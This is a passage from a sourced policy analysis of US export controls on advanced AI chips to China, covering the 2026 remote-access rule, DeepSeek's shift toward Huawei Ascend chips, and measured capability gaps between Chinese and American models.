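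This is a fairly good test of the argument that American sales would keep China dependent. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and Huang has said that its share has effectively fallen to zero. The United States offered chips far better than the H20, and Beijing kept most of them out. The offer alone couldn't make China dependent when its government had decided against dependence. Huang could reply that years of controls had pushed Beijing into that decision, and that an earlier offer would have worked. That is possible, though China was already replacing foreign technology before 2022.

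Beijing's refusal also prevented the outcome critics had feared. Some Chinese companies evidently wanted H200s, and if their government had approved large-scale imports, they could have bought hundreds of thousands of chips suited to training large models under the US policy. The small number of deliveries therefore doesn't show that the American conditions were strict.

### The limit on rented chips

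While these deals stalled, Chinese companies could rent American computing power. IFP estimated in October 2026 that remote access would provide about 24 per cent of China's total computing power by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. Renting could also give Chinese companies access to chips they couldn't buy at all, such as Blackwells.

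BIS released a rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also covers customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

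*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s*

The H800 has the same TPP, so DeepSeek's clusters for V3 and R1 are easy to compare with the threshold:

| Cluster | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 512 H800s, used for R1's added training | 8.1 million | 68% |
| 758 H100s or H800s | 12.0 million | 100% |
| 2,048 H800s, used for V3 | 32.4 million | 270% |

DeepSeek could have done the training that turned V3 into R1 on rented chips without reaching the threshold. The cluster that trained V3 itself was about 2.7 times the limit. But the rule doesn't limit how long a customer can use a smaller cluster. At the speed DeepSeek reported, 757 H800s, which are within the limit, could complete V3's full training run in about five months instead of two. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A run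 of 10²⁶ operations would take 757 H800s about 11 years, and one a tenth as large would take about 13 months. The threshold makes training near the frontier very slow, but it still allows smaller models and many kinds of experiment. Newer chips don't loosen the limit, because 334 B200s are enough to exceed it.

A Chinese company could try to rent just under the limit from several data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads as one system, even if they are connected only digitally. Sites training one model together would probably count as one system, but sites answering users' questions separately might not, so the rule may limit training more than inference. The rule also counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, which makes the limit tighter for each of them.

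To enforce this, BIS expects chip sellers to check who their customers' customers are. If a foreign data centre doesn't provide enough information about who is renting its chips, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a violation unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many licences it grants.

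National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The rule also exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. That may help ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that generate content, such as R1.

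A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to banned buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. This part is aimed at smuggling, which the remote-access threshold would not stop.

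The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year by between $44 billion and $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress said the rules wouldn't affect Nvidia's total revenue because other customers were waiting for its chips. She had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but if she was right, this supports Allen's view that controls cost Nvidia little while chips are scarce, and weakens the claim that they deprive American companies of money for research.

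Together, the H200 policy and the new rule were more lenient about Chinese customers buying chips than renting them. A Chinese company could receive a licence to buy 75,000 H200s for use in China, while a data centre in Malaysia needed a licence to rent 758 H200s to Chinese customers. Amodei had been less worried about rented chips because the United States could cut off access to them, unlike chips that China owned. One defence of the approach is that the government could control which chips were sold to China, while rentals could include the best ones.

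### Can BIS regulate a computing service?

BIS has authority over the export of goods, software and technology, but a company that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly give it authority to regulate remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule.

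BIS's answer is to regulate how the chips are used. It already required licences for some uses of exported goods, such as building a Chinese supercomputer. Under the new rule, a data centre that starts using its chips for a restricted purpose is making a "transfer", which needs a licence even if the chips never move. This is easier to defend when a seller ships new chips to a data centre that it knows serves Chinese companies than when a data centre bought its chips years ago and has taken on another customer. WilmerHale also notes that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition the licences due within 90 days would lift.

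Data centres may comply without waiting for a court to decide. Those that don't get a licence in time "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips can't easily ignore that threat.

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are for a company headquartered in China. BIS now also says this requirement already covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. If BIS is right, some rentals that seemed legal when DeepSeek was developing R1 involved a violation by the exporter. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres contestable. The best evidence against them is BIS's own statement in October 2023 that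 it was concerned about Chinese companies renting computing power and was still considering how to regulate it, which suggests that its rules did not already cover the largest rentals.

If BIS is right, any H100s that DeepSeek rented in Southeast Asia could be evidence of weak enforcement rather than a gap in the rules. This depends on whether DeepSeek used most of a data centre's capacity, which isn't publicly known.

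### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia and bought Nvidia chips. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

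Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation. BIS announced the remote-access rule on 15 November. On 23 November the government put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that Trump said he had persuaded the board to reinstate him.

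Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy around Huang had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The dates fit his claim but don't prove it. BIS had raised the problem of remote access in 2023, the House had passed a bill on it, and nobody could have written a 132-page rule in three days. The controversy more likely affected the timing of the rule's release than its content.

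There is good evidence of a dispute inside the government. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and several others had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but the decision belonged to Commerce. Trump said there were "two different views" and that both were acceptable. The scandal may have strengthened the officials who wanted tighter controls, but there is no public record of how the government reached its decision.

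Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The company had previously said there was no evidence of diversion. His testimony makes the reports of a large black market more credible, but it does not show whether DeepSeek bought from it.

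### Which proposals became policy

By December 2026, the government had acted on proposals from both sides of the dispute over R1:

| Proposal | Supporters in 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 | Amodei, RAND, IFP, Foundation for American Innovation | Adopted in April 2025, reversed that summer |
| Limit chips by memory bandwidth | IFP | Partly adopted, with a high ceiling in the H200 rule |
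| Keep the AI Diffusion Rule or add to it | Foundation for American Innovation | BIS stopped enforcement in May 2025 and repealed most of the rule in November 2026 |
| Restrict remote access | Foundation for American Innovation, and Amodei for large-scale use | Delayed until November 2026 |
| Update the rules faster | Amodei, RAND | Not achieved for remote access, which took three years |
| Check the location of chips | Foundation for American Innovation | Under consideration in Congress |
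| Sell China good chips but not the best | Villasenor | Adopted in December 2025, though Beijing blocked most imports |

The location checks are part of the Chip Security Act. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reports that on 12 November 2026 the chairmen of three House committees asked Congress to add the act to the annual defence bill, along with the Remote Access Security Act and two other bills on chip technology. A law would settle much of the argument over BIS's authority and would be harder for a president to trade away.

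DeepSeek's influence is easiest to see in Congress, where the House Select Committee cited R1 as a reason to oppose H20 sales and later criticised Nvidia for helping the company. BIS justified the H200 policy by the benefits of American leadership in AI, and the remote-access rule by the need to stop companies from getting around existing controls. Neither explanation mentions DeepSeek. R1 may still have influenced officials, because it drew attention to inference and to how much computing power Chinese companies could obtain legally.

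By late 2026, Chinese companies besides DeepSeek were also causing concern. The release of Kimi K3 by its competitor Moonshot in July 2026 led US policymakers to discuss restricting Chinese models themselves, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In the week before the remote-access rule, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The government didn't cite this claim when it announced the rule.

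Trade policy explains more of the changes. Lutnick tied the H20's return to magnets, and Trump presented the H200 sales as an agreement with Xi. China has threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule, and the US-China trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Huang's Nvidia comeback won't end 'malicious' US pressure, China warns* (2026). That is five weeks before existing data centres must have licences, so the rule could become part of another trade deal before BIS fully applies it.

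## DeepSeek's chips after R1

DeepSeek says it trained R1 on H800s, which it could no longer buy legally after October 2023. Over the next two years the company needed far more computing power to serve its new users and train larger models. By December 2026 it was reportedly still training on Nvidia chips, running some models on Huawei chips, and planning to train on Huawei chips too. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, because DeepSeek has become less open about its hardware.

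### The service limits of early 2025

DeepSeek restricted new sign-ups on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. The Chinese security company QiAnXin also reported attacks on DeepSeek that week, so DeepSeek probably didn't invent the explanation. But on 6 February it stopped selling credit for its API, the paid service that lets other companies' software use its models, citing a shortage of server resources. It resumed sales on 25 February, and the next day introduced discounts of 50 to 75 per cent for use when it was night in China. The discounts suggest it was still short of capacity at busier times.

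DeepSeek published figures for its service a few days later. Over 24 hours at the end of February, it ran V3 and R1 on an average of about 227 servers, with a peak of 278. Each server had eight H800s, so the peak was 2,224 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek had used to train V3.

DeepSeek's service used a small part of the fleet that SemiAnalysis had estimated a month earlier. If DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips, it was keeping most of them for other work while turning customers away. It did say it moved servers from answering users to research and training at night. But it also said it ran the whole service on H800s, which is odd for a company with tens of thousands of H20s, since the H20 is well suited to answering users. Either most of the H20s hadn't arrived or the estimate was too high.

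A lack of available chips therefore explains the halt in credit sales much better than cyberattacks do, and both may have contributed to the limit on sign-ups. It is harder to blame the chip shortage on export controls, because DeepSeek had gained millions of users within days and could still legally buy H20s. Overloaded services are also common at other AI companies. When DeepSeek tested its V4 model in 2026, it left some results for two Chinese competitors blank because their APIs were too busy, and it dropped OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from one set of tests because that API often failed to respond.

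DeepSeek's next chip shortage is better evidence about the export controls. When it released V4 in April 2026, DeepSeek said a lack of high-end hardware limited how many requests the larger version could handle, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected the problem to last until the second half of the year, when new Ascend 950 chips were due from Huawei, a Chinese supplier. DeepSeek was short of hardware even though it had had more than a year to prepare for the release.

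### The delayed successor to R1

Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release R2, the successor to R1, in early May but now wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek did not release R2 that spring. In June, The Information reported that Liang was dissatisfied with the model's performance.

The Financial Times gave a fuller explanation in August. According to its sources, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run on them, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training while still trying to use Ascend for inference. Labelling the training data had also taken longer than expected.

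If this account is right, part of the delay came from DeepSeek trying to use Chinese chips that weren't ready, partly under pressure from its own government. The cause wasn't a simple shortage of Nvidia chips, since DeepSeek evidently had enough of them to go back to. The US controls contributed to the extent that they gave Beijing a reason to apply that pressure. They don't explain the slow data labelling, and it is unclear whether they contributed to Liang's dissatisfaction.

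The delay was also partly a matter of naming, since DeepSeek released better reasoning models without calling any of them R2. It released an improved R1 in May 2025, and in August it combined its reasoning and general-purpose models in V3.1. V4 continued this approach, with one mode that answers directly and two that reason first. Still, the next major new model came 15 months after R1.

In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek made its clearest public statement of this period about limited computing power. It wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. DeepSeek planned to use more for later models. The statement is evidence that less computing power held V3.2 back, but DeepSeek didn't say why it had used less.

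### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

For V3, DeepSeek had published the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. It gave none of these in its account of how it trained V4, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026):

| | V3 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Pre-training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
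| Training chips | 2,048 H800s | Not stated |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | Not stated |
| Training cost | $5.576 million | Not stated |

The published figures are enough for a rough estimate. The work of pre-training grows with the number of parameters used for each token and with the number of tokens:

*(49 × 33) ÷ (37 × 14.8) ≈ 3*

V4-Pro therefore needed about three times as much computation as V3, or nearly 8 million GPU-hours on H800s at V3's efficiency. The smaller V4-Flash would add about 2 million. DeepSeek's old cluster of 2,048 chips would have taken more than six months to train both, but the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could have done it in about six weeks. These figures leave out experiments and the later stages of training, in which DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models to teach the final one. Still, DeepSeek could have pre-trained V4 on chips that were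 legal when Nvidia sold them.

The technical details suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, but don't show which ones. DeepSeek describes code that uses a form of memory sharing Nvidia introduced with its Hopper generation. V4 also stores many of its weights as 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips can process directly but Hopper chips can't. During training, however, DeepSeek converted them back to 8-bit numbers before calculating, so this step would have worked on either generation.

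A change in V4's design might seem to suggest newer chips. DeepSeek no longer limited each token to experts in four servers, as it had done in V3 to reduce traffic over the slow network between servers. In the V4 paper, it calculated how fast the connections between chips must be if communication is to take no longer than calculation. Each gigabyte per second is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second:

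| Speed of one H800 (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth needed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|
| 1,979 (theoretical maximum with 8-bit numbers) | about 320 |
| 386 (average during V3's pre-training) | about 63 |

V3's cluster had 50 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between servers. That is far too little for chips running at full speed but nearly enough at the speed they actually reached, so better software could explain the change as well as faster hardware could.

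DeepSeek also doesn't mention a shortage of computing power among V4's limitations, though the V3.2 paper did. The company may have found more chips or become more careful about discussing them.

### The Blackwell allegation

On 23 February 2026, two months before V4 came out, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department didn't respond. In the statement Reuters quoted, the Chinese embassy criticised the politicising of technology but didn't deny the claim.

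The Information had already reported in December 2025, also from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. In that account, smugglers installed servers containing the chips in data centres abroad, then took them apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and called it far-fetched.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips and that it would publicly claim to have trained the model on Huawei's chips, according to Business Day. DeepSeek made no such claim in its account of V4's training. It did not say which chips it trained on, which fits the first prediction but could also mean that it had simply stopped publishing such details. It did not hide its use of Nvidia hardware in general, since it published some of V4's code for Nvidia chips.

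Later reports support part of the allegation. In May, two people in the chip industry told the New York Times that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia chips for training. The article, which The Business Times carried as *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, didn't specify which Nvidia chips and noted that Chinese companies could rent them abroad. In September, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training a new model on Nvidia chips that it may have obtained through irregular channels, according to UDN's *DeepSeek模型訓練押注華為 最快Q4交付新一代晶片*. In November, Will DePue claimed that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had used Blackwells, the same generation the official had named.

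DeepSeek therefore probably trained V4 on Nvidia chips. The claim that these were Blackwells is plausible, but it comes from an official who showed no evidence and from other people whose sources are unknown and may overlap. The claim that the chips were in Inner Mongolia has the least support, though it matters most for judging the controls, because Blackwells there would mean that someone had broken the export rules. If DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, for example, it was probably using a gap that the US government didn't try to close until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

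### What DeepSeek and Huawei have done

DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers access to V4 several weeks before its release so they could adapt their software to it. Business Day's sources said that Nvidia and AMD got no such access, although AI companies normally provide it and DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia before. The early access presumably helped the Chinese chipmakers support V4 on release day. According to TrendForce, V4 ran that day on several makes of Chinese chip, including three generations of Huawei's Ascend, whereas previously only Nvidia's chips had such support at a model's launch.

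DeepSeek itself had also tested part of V4's software on Huawei's Ascend chips. The software divides the model's experts into small groups, so that a chip can calculate for one group while it exchanges data for the next. On Nvidia and Huawei hardware, inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with good conventional software, and up to 1.96 times as fast in some cases. DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of the software.

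In September 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei developed programming tools for Ascend chips on a system of 128 Ascend 950s, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). The tools are based on TileLang, a programming language that also works with chips from Nvidia, AMD and Apple. By making it easier to move software from Nvidia chips to Huawei's, they could weaken Lutnick's case for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

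Engineers have also used Ascend chips for V4's post-training, the stage that adjusts a finished base model for particular uses, but apparently without DeepSeek. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and three research institutes in Shenzhen had completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The article's source, a post by the Shenzhen government, didn't list DeepSeek among the partners. The partners didn't need DeepSeek's help because it had published V4's weights.

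One of the institutes, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, described such work in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Its engineers found that the publicly available training recipe used 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical computing speed for useful calculation. They eventually raised this to 34.22 per cent. At the lower efficiency, a company would need nearly three times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. DeepSeek got about 39 per cent of the H800's 16-bit speed when it pre-trained V3, although it did most of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers.

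The two main obstacles were communication and V4's unusual attention method. Communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' measured working time in one analysis. The attention method skips most of the earlier text, which saves calculation but requires the chip to fetch scattered pieces of data. Ascend chips fetched these slowly, leaving their calculating units mostly idle in the meantime. The engineers rewrote much of the code, partly with an AI agent.

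They then trained V4-Pro to solve planning problems such as scheduling and transport, raising its average score from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent. This was real training of a very large model on Chinese chips, but it took only a small fraction of the computing power needed for pre-training, so it doesn't show that a company could build a model like V4 on Ascend chips from scratch.

### What they plan to do

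Liang told investors in September that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He called this one of DeepSeek's biggest bets and said it had to succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, and to catch up with Nvidia within a few years. DeepSeek was then training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion.

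DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said Huawei might need more than a year to fill the order because it was short of parts such as advanced memory (Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*).

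This would be a very large increase. The Standard cites a calculation by mainland Chinese media that one Ascend 950 does about as much training work as one H100. If that is right, 160,000 Ascend 950s would provide about eight times the 20,000 H-series equivalents mentioned in the unconfirmed transcript of Liang's May meeting. They might still be too few to reach the frontier. According to a report relayed by UDN, Liang estimated in May that matching OpenAI's best model would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, and that too few Huawei chips were available to make the switch.

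Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek will use the new chips for training. Bloomberg's sources said in September that it would use the 950DTs to run models and had no current plan to train on them, although Huawei had designed them for training. In early November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next major model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the planned core hardware and gives 2027 as the likely date. DeepSeek may have changed its mind or may intend to train on a separate delivery. Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*.

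Training V5 on Ascend was still only a plan in these reports. DeepSeek had reportedly tried to train R2 on Ascend chips and failed. The newer chips and software may solve the problems it had in 2025, but V5 will be DeepSeek's first real test of whether they do.

DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design future AI chips, according to two people quoted in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) describes the relationship as closer than the usual one between a supplier and a customer. In the V4 paper, DeepSeek had already advised chipmakers, among other things, to stop adding interconnect bandwidth once calculation becomes the bottleneck, and to leave enough spare power for a chip to calculate, read memory and communicate at the same time.

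DeepSeek is also developing an inference chip, which could reduce its dependence on both Nvidia and Huawei. In July 2026 the project was at an early stage, and DeepSeek was talking to chip designers, manufacturers and memory companies (The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say*). Like Huawei, DeepSeek faces US rules that keep Chinese chip designers out of the most advanced foreign factories and restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

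### Do the controls bind, leak or speed up substitution?

DeepSeek's continued use of Nvidia chips suggests that the controls restrict its supply but don't cut it off. A company that could buy enough good chips openly would have little reason to smuggle them or depend on data centres abroad. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short China was of chips of its own. If DeepSeek did use smuggled chips, that inference is sound, but it would also mean that enforcement had failed to keep the best American chips from one of the most closely watched companies in China.

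The turn to Huawei supports the critics' argument that the controls encourage China to replace American technology. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the New York Times that the controls were "forcing China to build an alternative stack". Liang's remarks to investors are good evidence for this, because he was describing where he intended to put the company's resources. The project to design an inference chip began around mid-2025, soon after the H20 restriction, but the timing alone doesn't show that the restriction caused it.

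These two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of work. DeepSeek has moved to Huawei chips first for inference, which is easier to switch to new hardware, and has kept using Nvidia chips for training. Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights, a former Commerce Department official, thinks the controls have both limited China's supply of advanced chips and pushed its companies to innovate.

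Besides the controls, pressure from Beijing helps explain the move. Beijing told companies to buy Chinese chips even when the United States offered them the H200, and Chinese officials reportedly pressed DeepSeek to train R2 on Ascend. The plan to train V5 on Huawei's chips became public 12 days before the US government announced its remote-access rule, so the rule didn't cause the plan, though it could make it more urgent. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the Shanghai investor Bob Chen described the rule and American efforts to prevent distillation as a "total lockdown" in the short term, but also as a huge boost for domestic chips.

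The ban on Nvidia's chips gives DeepSeek a reason to order from Huawei, but the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment help explain why Huawei can't fill the order quickly.

One company's experience can't show how large either effect is. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have bought or built without the controls, and it is not a typical Chinese AI company. It had a wealthy parent, an early stock of A100s and, after R1, the attention of the US and Chinese governments. Others may have moved away from Nvidia sooner. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

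DeepSeek's plans are also weak evidence of how much computing power China as a whole will have. Huawei makes a limited number of chips, and other customers want them too. If Huawei gives DeepSeek priority, DeepSeek could replace much of its Nvidia hardware while other Chinese companies wait longer for their chips.

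## Measured gaps between Chinese and American AI

During 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from just over one month to about eight months. IFP estimated that by December the top American companies had about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Critics of the controls cite the small gap between the models, while supporters cite the large gap in computing power. How useful either gap is as evidence about the controls depends on how analysts measured it and what else could have caused it.

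### The lag between models

Analysts usually measure the lag by taking a Chinese model's benchmark score and finding how much earlier an American model first reached it. A single benchmark works poorly for this because strong models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale.

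From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the second estimate compares open models with closed ones regardless of country.

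The US government estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, it concluded that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI also used a statistical model, in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty:

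*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4-Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's results for individual benchmarks help explain the difference:

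| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
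| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro was slightly behind in science and mathematics but far behind on the last three benchmarks, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. The ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench tasks aren't public, so developers can't easily train on them. The hacking challenges come from a public website, so secrecy doesn't explain V4-Pro's low score on them. American companies may have trained their models more for this kind of work.

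CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick tests because V4-Pro had failed them. But it weighted five subjects equally, and two of V4-Pro's weakest, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each in the published results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and points out that the gap was widening in CAISI's data but roughly constant on the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

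yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put V4-Pro only 2.2 months behind on that index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were four to seven months behind. It had estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Estimates for V4-Pro therefore ranged from about two to eight months, depending on the tests and how analysts weighted them.

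### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Estimates for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, varied just as much. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

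Scaling01 also made a forward estimate of when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. If both countries' trends continued, that would happen in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The forward estimate is less certain because it depends on a forecast, and Mythos Preview's ECI score was itself an estimate. But it is more relevant to policymakers, who want to know how long an American lead will last.

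Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth two months later, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

Moonshot released the weights of its next model, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is better suited to comparisons over time because its tests stay the same. On it, K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Customers had been able to use K3.1 Pro online since 23 October, and counted from that date, the lag at launch was 52 days.

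The gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index can change when the index's tests change. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch, three points below the leader. By 27 November it scored 47 and the new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests between the two reports, which presumably explains why Kimi's score fell by eight points. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 18-point gap in Tom's Hardware's figures.

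Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was 3 per cent behind the best Anthropic model on the LiveBench benchmark, scoring 81.1 against 83.4. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But the last few points on a benchmark can be much harder to gain than earlier ones, so a 3 per cent gap could still mean a lag of many months.

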